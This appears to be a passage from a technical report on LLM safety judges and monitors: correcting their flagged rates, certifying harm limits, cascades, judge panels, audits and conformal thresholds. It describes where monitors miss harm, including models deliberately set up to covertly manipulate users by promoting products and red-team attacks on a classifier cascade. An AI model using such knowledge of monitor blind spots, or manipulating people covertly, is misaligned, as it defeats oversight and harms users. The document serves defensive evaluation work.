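If a judge has the same recall and specificity on two models, the difference between their flagged rates equals J times the difference between their harm rates. A weak judge therefore makes an improvement or decline in safety look smaller than it is. In the compression test, the 14-billion-parameter judge found about a third of the increase that people found, which is consistent with a J of about 0.32.

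Measuring a judge's error rates once and applying them to every model saves a lot of labelling, but it can make comparisons between models badly wrong. Rogan–Gladen allows this reuse, while prediction-powered inference doesn't, because its adjustment is specific to one model's outputs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which two models answered biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers (J = 0.09) than Qwen's (J = 0.38). With shared error rates, the corrected comparison put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points.

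Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence but gave an interval more than 100 points wide. The tuned prediction-powered method identified the right winner, though it estimated the lead at about 15 points. On mathematics questions, where the judge's J did not differ clearly between the models, using the same error rates for both models still put Gemma 9 points behind when the two were practically tied.

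Fiedler recommends reporting each model's J and the difference in J between models, all with intervals. A large difference is a reason not to use the same error rates across models, but a small one doesn't prove that doing so is safe. These tests were about correct answers rather than harm, but the same problem could arise with harm if one model's harmful replies are blunt and another's are polite.

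### Certifying that a harm rate is below a limit

Sometimes a developer only needs to know whether a model's harm rate is below a limit. The test in *Noisy but Valid* answers this with a small human-labelled set and a large judged one. Feng and colleagues allow a chosen risk, usually 5%, of certifying a model that is actually at or above the limit. The test has four steps:

1. Estimate the judge's recall and false-alarm rate from the human labels.
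2. Work out what flagged rate a model exactly at the limit would have.
3. Subtract a margin for sampling error in the flagged rate, the recall and the false-alarm rate.
4. Certify the model if its flagged rate is below the result.

Suppose the limit is 10%, the judge reads 10,000 outputs, and people label 1,000 and find 50 harmful. The judge catches 90% of the harmful outputs and flags 4% of the harmless ones, so it would flag 12.6% of outputs from a model at the limit (0.9 × 10% + 0.04 × 90%). The margin is 1.3 points, so the model passes if the judge flags less than 11.3%, which corresponds to a corrected harm rate of 8.5%. With the 1,000 human labels alone, the model would pass if people found less than 8.4% harmful, so the judge's 10,000 verdicts add almost nothing.

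Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when the judge makes a safe model more likely to pass. For a model with a true harm rate of 5%, the judge in this example fails the condition, but a judge with 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate meets it easily. A very weak judge makes the test useless. If the limit were 5% and the team used Gao's judge with Gao's labels, a model would pass only if the judge flagged less than 0.86% of its outputs. But the judge flags about 0.9% of harmless outputs, so even a model that never produced harm would probably fail.

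In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot answers, the test kept wrong certifications to about 5%. Tests built on prediction-powered inference usually certified more of the safe models, especially when the judge was poor, but Feng and colleagues' method shows which of the judge's error rates is causing the problem. Its guarantee is approximate and is weakest when the labelled set contains very few failures. It also assumes that the human labels are correct. A team that tries several judges needs separate data to choose between them, because reusing the same labels would make the chosen judge look better than it is.

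### How many human labels can a judge save?

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that no unbiased method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half if the judge is no better at its task than the evaluated model is at its own. This holds however many outputs the judge reads.

In a safety test, the model's score is the share of its outputs that are safe, and the judge's score is how often it agrees with people. A judge that calls everything safe agrees with people exactly as often as the model is safe, so the limit applies to any judge that is no more accurate than that. When harm is rare, this includes some judges with excellent recall. If 1% of outputs were harmful, the *SARSteer* judge could reduce the number of labels needed by at most about 6%.

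Dorner and colleagues found that savings above half were rare in practice too. On multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, they occurred only when leading models of the time judged much weaker ones. The limit applies to estimating an overall rate from a random sample. A judge can save more if judging is much easier than the task itself, or if there is enough data to train a specialised classifier. Using the judge's scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts also helps somewhat.

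### When the mix of harms changes

A judge's overall miss rate depends on the mix of explicit and subtle harm. Suppose a judge misses 5% of explicit harms and 60% of subtle ones. If 90% of the harms are explicit, it misses 10.5% overall (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 60%). If only 30% are explicit, it misses 43.5%.

This could happen after a developer trains a model to avoid explicit harm. Suppose 3% of outputs are harmful both before and after the training, but the explicit share of those harmful outputs falls from 90% to 30%. Ignoring false alarms, the flagged rate would fall from 2.7% to 1.7%. The developer would see a 37% improvement even though the amount of harm had not changed. Dividing the new flagged rate by the old recall would give 1.9%, still far below the true 3%.

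The judge's flags also understate the share of harms that are subtle. After the training, 70% of the harms are subtle, but only about half of the flagged harms are subtle, because the judge misses most of them. If the miss rate for each type of harm stays the same, the team can recalculate the overall miss rate for a new mix of types, but it has to estimate that mix from human labels that include outputs the judge cleared.

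The miss rate may depend on quite specific types of harm. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, reliability varied with the kind of clinical error, and a 27-billion-parameter model with medical training did worse than its general-purpose counterpart, particularly on medication doses. A miss rate measured mostly on other errors would be a poor estimate for a service that often advises on doses.

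### Do recall and specificity stay the same?

The Rogan–Gladen correction still works when the new data contain more or less harm than the labelled data, as long as the judge's recall and specificity stay the same. Prediction-powered inference fails in this case because the gap between the judge's rate and the human rate changes with the amount of harm. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations where only the harm rate changed.

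In real data, other things usually change as well. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) tests an LLM judge on an established set of hate-speech examples and on 900 newly generated outputs. The judge's recall was almost identical on the two sets, at 91.8% and 91.9%. This is some evidence that a miss rate may carry over to new data, at least for a familiar harm like hate speech.

But the published figures imply that specificity rose from about 82% to 91%. On the new outputs, the judge flagged about 30% as hateful, and people found about 26% hateful. Correcting the judge's 30% with the old recall and specificity gives 17%, which is further from the human figure than the uncorrected rate. A stable miss rate therefore doesn't guarantee that the correction will improve the estimate.

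Other measurements have not carried over to new data. The HarmBench classifier caught 97% of the harmful responses in Gao's test, but *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that on new data it caught only 30% of the harmful outputs that at least one of two judges flagged. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard was 91% accurate on published test prompts and 34% accurate on newly written ones.

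*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares the verdicts of four safety judges, including the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3, with human labels. The researchers put 100 harmful requests to four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using one plain and four adversarial methods. People labelled 6,642 of the outputs on a five-point scale, with 3 or more counting as harmful.

The paper's main comparison used a subset of 2,746 outputs, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges did only slightly better on average. The paper reports accuracy rather than recall, so the poor results could come from misses, false alarms or both.

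| What changed | Effect on the judges |
|---|---|
| Method of making the request | One judge's ability to rank harmful outputs above harmless ones ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 on one model's outputs, where 0.5 is chance |
| Model that wrote the output | On plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was 45% accurate for an 8-billion-parameter Llama and 58% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma |
| Subject of the request | Accuracy varied between categories of harm, and more widely between individual requests |

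Changing the threshold would not have helped much, because the ranking scores were close to chance. Combining judges didn't help much either. On some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong.

These results look worse than they would in ordinary use, because people labelled only outputs that another judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged. That removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to classify. By the paper's counts, people found only 1,437 of the 6,642 outputs harmful, so most of the test consisted of StrongREJECT's false alarms. Similar judges may well make the same mistakes. The test also left out every harm that StrongREJECT missed. The audit is good evidence that judges struggle with difficult outputs, but it can't give a miss rate for all outputs.

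The judges' errors were large enough to change the kind of comparisons that papers publish. In one case, the attack that a judge rated most successful became the least successful after the researchers multiplied each success rate by the judge's precision. This corrects for false alarms but not for missed harms, so the true success rates could be higher. The paper also offers a set of 41 requests on which the judges averaged 70% accuracy. Using this set would make comparisons more reliable, but it would do so by leaving out the requests on which judges are least accurate.

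Reweighting old labels to match new data can sometimes replace fresh labelling. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) gives the conditions for this when the kind of text changes. Similar texts must still deserve the same labels, and the old data must cover everything in the new data. Reweighting therefore can't account for a type of subtle harm that never appeared among the labelled outputs.

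A team can instead label a sample of the new data and compare the judge's error rates on the old and new datasets. With about 60 harmful outputs from each dataset, the team would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recall from 90% to 70%.

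## Should a judge flag outputs, clear them, or both?

Flagging an output means marking it as suspect, and clearing it means skipping further checks because the judge called it "safe". A judge can be good at one and nearly useless at the other, because flagging depends on how informative its "harmful" verdicts are, while clearing depends on its "safe" verdicts.

### What a verdict does to the odds

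A likelihood ratio measures how much a verdict should change someone's estimate that an output is harmful. There is one for each verdict:

- "Harmful": recall divided by the false-alarm rate.
- "Safe": miss rate divided by specificity.

The odds of harm after the verdict equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means the verdict carries no information.

Gao's test had about 270 harmful responses and 326 harmless ones. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 flagged 47 of the harmful responses and 3 of the harmless ones, so its "harmful" verdict multiplies the odds that a response is harmful by (47/270)/(3/326), or about 19. Its "safe" verdict multiplies those odds by (223/270)/(323/326), or 0.83. The trained HarmBench classifier missed 7 harmful responses and cleared 274 harmless ones, so its "safe" verdict multiplies the odds by (7/270)/(274/326), or 0.03.

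If 10% of outputs are harmful, the odds that a given output is harmful are 1 to 9, or 0.111. A "safe" verdict from the 7-billion-parameter judge lowers those odds to 0.111 × 0.83 = 0.093, a probability of 8.5%. A "safe" verdict from the classifier lowers the probability to 0.3%.

| Judge | "Harmful" multiplies odds by | "Safe" multiplies odds by | From 10%: after "harmful" | From 10%: after "safe" | From 1%: after "harmful" | From 1%: after "safe" |
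|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.7 | 0.95 | 52% | 9.5% | 8.9% | 0.95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19 | 0.83 | 68% | 8.5% | 16% | 0.83% |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 5.2 | 0.40 | 36% | 4.3% | 4.9% | 0.40% |
| HarmBench classifier (13B) | 6.1 | 0.03 | 40% | 0.3% | 5.8% | 0.03% |

The results for the two Qwen models support using a judge only to flag outputs. When the larger model flags an output, the chance that it is harmful rises from 10% to 68%. When the model calls an output safe, that chance barely falls, so a team would have almost no reason to skip checks on the outputs it clears.

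The ratio for this judge's flags could be anywhere from about 6 to 58, because it is estimated from only three false alarms. The ratio for its "safe" verdicts is much more certain, at 0.79 to 0.88, so the case against using the judge to clear outputs like these is stronger than the case for using it to flag them.

### Why "99% of safe verdicts are correct" can mean nothing

At 1% prevalence, 100 of every 10,000 outputs are harmful. The 7-billion-parameter judge would call about 9,891 of the 10,000 outputs safe, including about 83 harmful ones. More than 99% of its "safe" verdicts would be right, although it would have missed 83% of the harmful outputs.

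That 99% comes almost entirely from the rarity of harm, just as it would for a judge that called everything safe. The HarmBench classifier's "safe" verdicts would be right 99.97% of the time, compared with 99.2% for the 7-billion-parameter judge. Although these figures are close, harm is about 27 times as common among the outputs the 7-billion-parameter judge passes as among those the classifier passes. It is more useful to compare the chance of harm before the verdict with the chance after it.

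The problem gets worse as harm becomes rarer, and some kinds of harm are much rarer than 1%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a family of models, forecasts that 0.07% of replies from the largest model would contain disallowed sexual content and 0.0086% would break the harassment policy. To make these forecasts, OpenAI used the new model to regenerate the last reply in a sample of past conversations, then labelled the results automatically. OpenAI cautions that such labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour, so the true rates could be quite different.

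### Flags also weaken when harm is rare

One objection to using the judge only to flag outputs is that rarity also makes its flags less reliable. At 1% prevalence, only about 16% of the 7-billion-parameter judge's flags would be correct. That share would fall to 1.3% at 0.07% prevalence, and to about one flag in 600 at 8.6 in 100,000.

In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) make this objection about covert manipulation, which they call "hidden intentions". They define ten categories, including emotional manipulation, undisclosed product promotion and false claims of expertise. To create test cases with known answers, they set up two small models to misbehave only on chosen topics. One version, for example, promoted Mercedes whenever a user asked about cars. The test used 4,000 prompts, half of which triggered the manipulation.

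The labels record whether the setup was meant to produce manipulation. Three annotators, two of them authors, checked a tenth of the answers without seeing the labels. Their majority view matched the label in 87.5% to 100% of cases, depending on the category.

Ten judges then read each prompt and answer. When their instructions asked about manipulation without naming the type, their errors varied widely. The last two columns below are calculated from the average error rates, assuming 1% of answers are manipulative.

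| Judge | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Flags that would be correct | Chance of harm after "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 1% | 90% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2% | 66% | 1.5% | 0.06% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 19% | 4% | 0.25% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 40% | 4% | 13% | 0.4% |
| o3 | 52% | 3% | 14% | 0.5% |

Telling GPT-4.1 which category to look for lowered its miss rate to 12% and its false-alarm rate to 10%, but only about 8% of its flags would be correct if 1% of answers were manipulative. A team looking for unknown kinds of manipulation can't name the category in advance. Giving GPT-4.1 all ten definitions cut its miss rate to 9% but raised its false-alarm rate to 29%. The reasoning model o3 still missed a third of the manipulative answers with all ten definitions. Srivastav and colleagues read the reasoning of another judge, the 32-billion-parameter QwQ, and found that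 its reasoning often led it to treat manipulation as harmless.

The paper concludes that current auditing can't reliably detect covert influence in deployed models, and notes that its test was easy because the manipulation was overt and occurred in single replies. The results support that conclusion for automatic enforcement, since a system that blocked every answer o3 flagged would block about six harmless answers for each manipulative one.

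But a weak flag can still save a reviewer time. If 1% of answers are manipulative, a reviewer reading at random would read 100 answers to find a manipulative one. A reviewer reading only flagged answers would read about 7 with o3 as the judge and about 24 with GPT-4.1. With Gemma, the reviewer would read about 90, hardly better than chance.

Gemma is also a counterexample to the rule that small judges should only flag outputs. Its flags provide almost no information, but its rare "safe" verdicts cut the odds of harm by a factor of about ten. The leak judges that flagged more than 80% of the facts they saw have a similar profile. However, such judges clear very little. Gemma passed only a tenth of the harmless answers, so reviewers would still have to read the other nine-tenths.

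### Unflagged outputs are usually released anyway

A chatbot's reply reaches the user within seconds unless the judge flags it, whether or not the team trusts a "safe" verdict. Under a flag-only policy, the system still delivers the 97% or 99% of replies that aren't flagged, so one could argue that the policy has the same effect as clearing them.

Using a judge to clear outputs as well as flag them changes what the team can claim and which other checks it keeps. After screening 10,000 outputs and flagging 300, a team with the 7-billion-parameter judge can report that the judge flagged 3%, but not that the other 97% were safe. If the team then drops a second check, excludes unflagged outputs from its audits, or uses them as training examples of good behaviour, it is clearing them. Researchers do the same when they count every unflagged output in a benchmark as harmless.

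### When a "safe" verdict is good enough

Some judges miss so few harmful outputs that a team can reasonably rely on their "safe" verdicts for a defined class of outputs. The HarmBench classifier is one example, and the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter judge in the *SARSteer* audit is another. The *SARSteer* judge missed 3 of 186 harmful answers to openly harmful requests, which gives its "safe" verdict a ratio of about 0.02.

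Whether that is low enough depends on how common harm is and what a mistake costs. A simple rule is to clear an output when

(chance of harm after "safe") × (cost of a missed harm) < (cost of a review).

Suppose a missed harm costs 1,000 times as much as a review and 1% of outputs are harmful. After a "safe" verdict from the 7-billion-parameter judge, an output still has a 0.83% chance of being harmful. The expected cost of skipping the review is therefore 0.83% × 1,000, or about 8.3 times the cost of the review, so someone should review the output. After a "safe" verdict from the HarmBench classifier, the expected cost is only about 0.3 times the cost of a review, so the team can clear the output.

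The totals for 10,000 outputs show how much this matters. They assume that reviewers make no mistakes.

| Policy | Outputs reviewed | Harms missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 0 | 100 | 100,000 |
| Review only what the 7B judge flags | 109 | 82.6 | 82,700 |
| Review everything | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Review only what the classifier flags | 1,677 | 2.6 | 4,270 |

Under these costs, the 7-billion-parameter judge saves no reviews, because the rule requires one whichever verdict the judge gives. The judge becomes useful if the team can't review everything. With time for only 109 reviews, the team would find about 17 harms by reading the outputs the judge flags, but only one by reading 109 outputs at random.

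The decision to clear outputs that the classifier labels "safe" holds across the 95% interval for its miss rate, because the expected cost of skipping a review stays below 0.7. The decision is more sensitive to prevalence. If more than about 3% of outputs were harmful, even the classifier's "safe" verdict would leave too much risk to skip review. The 7-billion-parameter judge could clear outputs only if prevalence were below 0.12%, and below 0.1% the rule would allow skipping review without any judge.

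Severity matters just as much. If preventing one harm justified 100,000 reviews instead of 1,000, the classifier's "safe" verdict would no longer be enough to skip review at 1% prevalence. A review also prevents harm only if the reviewer notices it. If reviewers catch 40% of subtle harms, the left side of the rule shrinks to 40% of its value. Under the rule, the team would then review fewer outputs, but only because the reviews work badly, so it should first try to improve them.

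The biggest risk is relying on a good ratio for outputs unlike those it was measured on. *Escaping Alignment* reports that the HarmBench classifier caught only 30% of harmful outputs on new data. If its specificity stayed the same, a "safe" verdict on that data would multiply the odds of harm by 0.83, the same as the 7-billion-parameter judge's. A team should therefore define the class it wants to clear narrowly, for example "answers to openly harmful requests in English", and measure the miss rate on that class. A judge that misses 5% of explicit harms and 60% of subtle ones may be able to clear outputs of explicit harm, but its "safe" verdict is very weak evidence that they contain no subtle harm, so they would still need another check for that.

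### Cheap-first cascades

In a cascade, a judge that takes little compute reads every output and passes suspicious ones to a judge that takes more. According to Anthropic, which uses a cascade to guard its Claude models, the first stage can raise many false alarms without annoying users because the outputs it flags go to a better classifier instead of being refused.

But the first stage also clears everything it doesn't pass on, so the cascade's recall can't exceed the first stage's. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 first, a cascade would catch at most about 17% of the harm in Gao's test, even if the second judge were perfect. A first stage needs high recall much more than high precision.

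In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's system, which screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an earlier two-stage version, they set the first threshold to catch the vast majority of harmful examples from internal attack tests and the second to flag 0.1% of a public set of ordinary conversations. These settings suit a stage that clears followed by a stage that flags, because the first threshold limits misses and the second limits false alarms.

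In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to internal activations that the protected model already computes, so it takes almost no extra compute to run. During a month of testing on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the exchanges that reached the second stage were therefore flagged for refusal. The cascade used about a fortieth of the compute needed to run a single larger classifier on everything.

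The probe alone cleared the other 94.5% of traffic, and neither account reports a miss rate for it. The evidence that it misses little comes from people who tried to break the system. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one serious weakness, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. This is strong evidence about deliberate attacks in one dangerous field, but not about harms that arise without an attacker, such as bad advice in a supportive tone.

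OpenAI published error rates for both stages of a similar system in its safety report on ChatGPT agent. The first stage checks whether a text is about biology, and the second, a reasoning model, checks whether a biology text gives dangerous help.

| Stage | Test material | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Sample resembling real traffic, with synthetic labels | 96% | 74% |
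| Reasoning monitor | Difficult cases labelled by biology experts | 84% | 65% |

Multiplying the two recalls gives about 80%, but this doesn't measure the system's recall on dangerous biology. The first recall covers all biology texts, and dangerous ones may be easier or harder to recognise. The second comes from deliberately hard cases, including some that an earlier version of the monitor had missed.

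The first stage in this design only has to recognise the subject of a potential harm, which is easier for a small model than recognising the harm itself. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the same approach for self-harm, where small, fast classifiers with high recall select content for a slower reasoning model to assess. The savings matter because this kind of reasoning took up to 16% of total computing power in some recent launches. A topic filter helps much less with prejudice or manipulation, which can appear in a conversation about anything.

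A cascade can also use a cheap judge both to flag outputs and to clear them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on classifiers for Google's models, describes a cascade with two thresholds. A probe decides the cases that score outside the thresholds, and a language model reads those in between. Moving the thresholds further apart sends more outputs to the language model, which raises the cost.

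*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) examines the same trade-off in a cascade that starts with very small classifiers. Widening the band of uncertain scores around the threshold sends more texts to the next stage and lowers the miss rate, but tripling the margin on each side from 0.05 to 0.15 barely changed the F1 score on four of five datasets. On the fifth, which covered toxic language, the wider margin sent most texts to the last stage and raised the average response time from 59 to 75 milliseconds. The threshold for that dataset was 0.15, so the band probably included every score from 0 to 0.30, where most harmless text would fall.

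Sending uncertain cases for a second review helps only with harms that make the first judge uncertain. If a small judge gives a manipulative reply a harm score near zero, the reply will fall outside any reasonable range of uncertain scores and won't be sent on.

### Panels that flag if any judge flags

Another way to reduce misses is to run several judges and flag an output if any of them flags it. If two judges each missed 30% of harms independently, together they would miss 9%, but in practice judges tend to miss the same harms.

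Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, tried to avoid this by giving two judges different evidence about what an AI agent had done. One read the record of the agent's actions and its final message. The other inspected the computer afterwards, without seeing that record. For instance, if an agent emails a file to a group that includes an outsider, the record may look routine, but the group's membership list shows that the file leaked. Both judges used the same model, which was not small.

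Across three test environments, both judges gave a verdict on 127 harms. Both caught 66, exactly one caught 43, and neither caught 18. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed about 11, given each judge's miss rate. Most of the shared misses came from the only environment with human labels, which had 61 harmful and 86 harmless cases.

| Rule | Harms missed, of 61 | False alarms, of 86 | "Safe" multiplies odds by |
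|---|---|---|---|
| Judge that read the record | 20 | 6 | 0.35 |
| Judge that inspected the computer | 22 | 14 | 0.43 |
| Flag if either flags | 14 | 15 | 0.28 |

If the two judges' errors were independent, a "safe" verdict from both would multiply the odds by 0.35 × 0.43, or 0.15. The actual figure was 0.28, only a little better than the record-reading judge achieved alone, and false alarms more than doubled. Some of those extra alarms may be correct, because the human annotators worked from the record and could have missed harms visible only on the computer.

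Sending a person only the cases on which the judges disagree reduces human review, but the person never sees the harms that both judges pass. In the human-labelled environment, the judges disagreed on 24 of 147 cases. They agreed on the other 123, but 19 of those verdicts were wrong, and 14 of the 19 were harms that both had passed.

In the same environment, a single judge with both the record and access to the computer caught 69% of the harms, compared with 77% for two judges combined. The single judge also checked the computer only about half as often as the judge without the record. Setia and colleagues think that a judge stops investigating on its own when it already has an account of events.

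Judges that work in different ways work better together than judges that are nearly the same. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of their probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with a classifier blocked more attacks than combining the two classifiers. They chose the weights for each pair on the test data, which inflates the results, but equal weights did almost as well for the best pair.

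A team considering a panel should also try lowering one judge's threshold instead, which did almost as well in Karne's test of guard models.

### Random audits of cleared outputs

The judges' verdicts don't reveal shared misses or confident misses, so the team has to look for them among the outputs it cleared. OpenAI searches for missed attacks on its biology safeguards through a bug bounty, social media and real traffic. These searches can find weaknesses quickly, but the team needs a random sample to estimate how much harm remains.

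If missing one harm is as bad as doing 1,000 reviews, clearing is justified only if less than 0.1% of cleared outputs are harmful. By the rule of three, a team would have to audit about 3,000 cleared outputs and find no harmful ones to show this with 95% confidence. That would take a month for a team that cleared 10,000 outputs a day and audited 1% of them. Even a judge as good as the HarmBench classifier would often fail this audit, because 3,000 of its cleared outputs would contain about one harm on average.

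Noticing that a judge has stopped working takes a much smaller sample. Suppose the classifier's recall fell from 97% to 30% when users began asking about something new. At 1% prevalence, the share of harmful outputs among those cleared would rise from 0.03% to 0.83%. If the team treats two or more harmful outputs among 500 cleared ones as a warning, it would have a 92% chance of noticing the change and about a 1% chance of a false warning. Collecting that sample takes five days at 100 audited outputs a day.

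The team should continue the audit for as long as it clears outputs, with heavier sampling of conversations where subtle harm is likely.

### Capping the miss rate in advance

If a judge returns a score, the team can choose a threshold that keeps the expected miss rate below a limit. Conformal methods do this without assuming anything about how the scores are distributed.

The team collects *m* outputs that people have labelled harmful and has the judge score them. For a maximum miss rate of *α*, the team calculates *k* = *α*(*m* + 1), rounded down, and sets the threshold at the *k*-th lowest score. The judge flags every output that scores at or above the threshold. With 60 harmful outputs and a maximum miss rate of 5%, *k* is 3, so the threshold is the third-lowest score.

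This works because a new harmful output of the same kind, when ranked with the other 60, is equally likely to take any of the 61 places. The judge misses it only if it falls in the bottom three, which has a probability of 3/61, or 4.9%. With fewer than 19 harmful outputs, *k* is zero for a 5% limit, so the judge can guarantee the limit only by flagging everything.

The guarantee holds on average over all the sets of 60 the team might have collected. For any one set, the true miss rate could be higher, with about a 5% chance that it exceeds 10%. A team that wants 95% confidence that its own threshold misses less than 5% has to set that threshold more strictly, at the lowest of the 60 scores.

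The decision rule can set the highest miss rate at which a judge should clear outputs. If 1% of outputs are harmful and missing one is as bad as having to do 1,000 reviews, the judge's miss rate must be below about a tenth of its specificity, the share of harmless outputs it passes. For a judge with 84% specificity, the limit is about 8%.

The method caps misses but not false alarms. If subtle harms score no higher than harmless text, the threshold will drop until the judge flags nearly everything. This is inconvenient, but it shows that the judge can't clear that kind of output.

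The 60 harmful outputs must also resemble those the judge will later evaluate. If the judge flagged all of them, or if most are explicit but later harms are subtle, the real miss rate could be far above the limit. The team should draw the examples from both cleared and flagged outputs and set a separate limit for subtle harm. If the team can't tell beforehand which kind of harm an output might contain, it should apply the lower of the two thresholds to everything.
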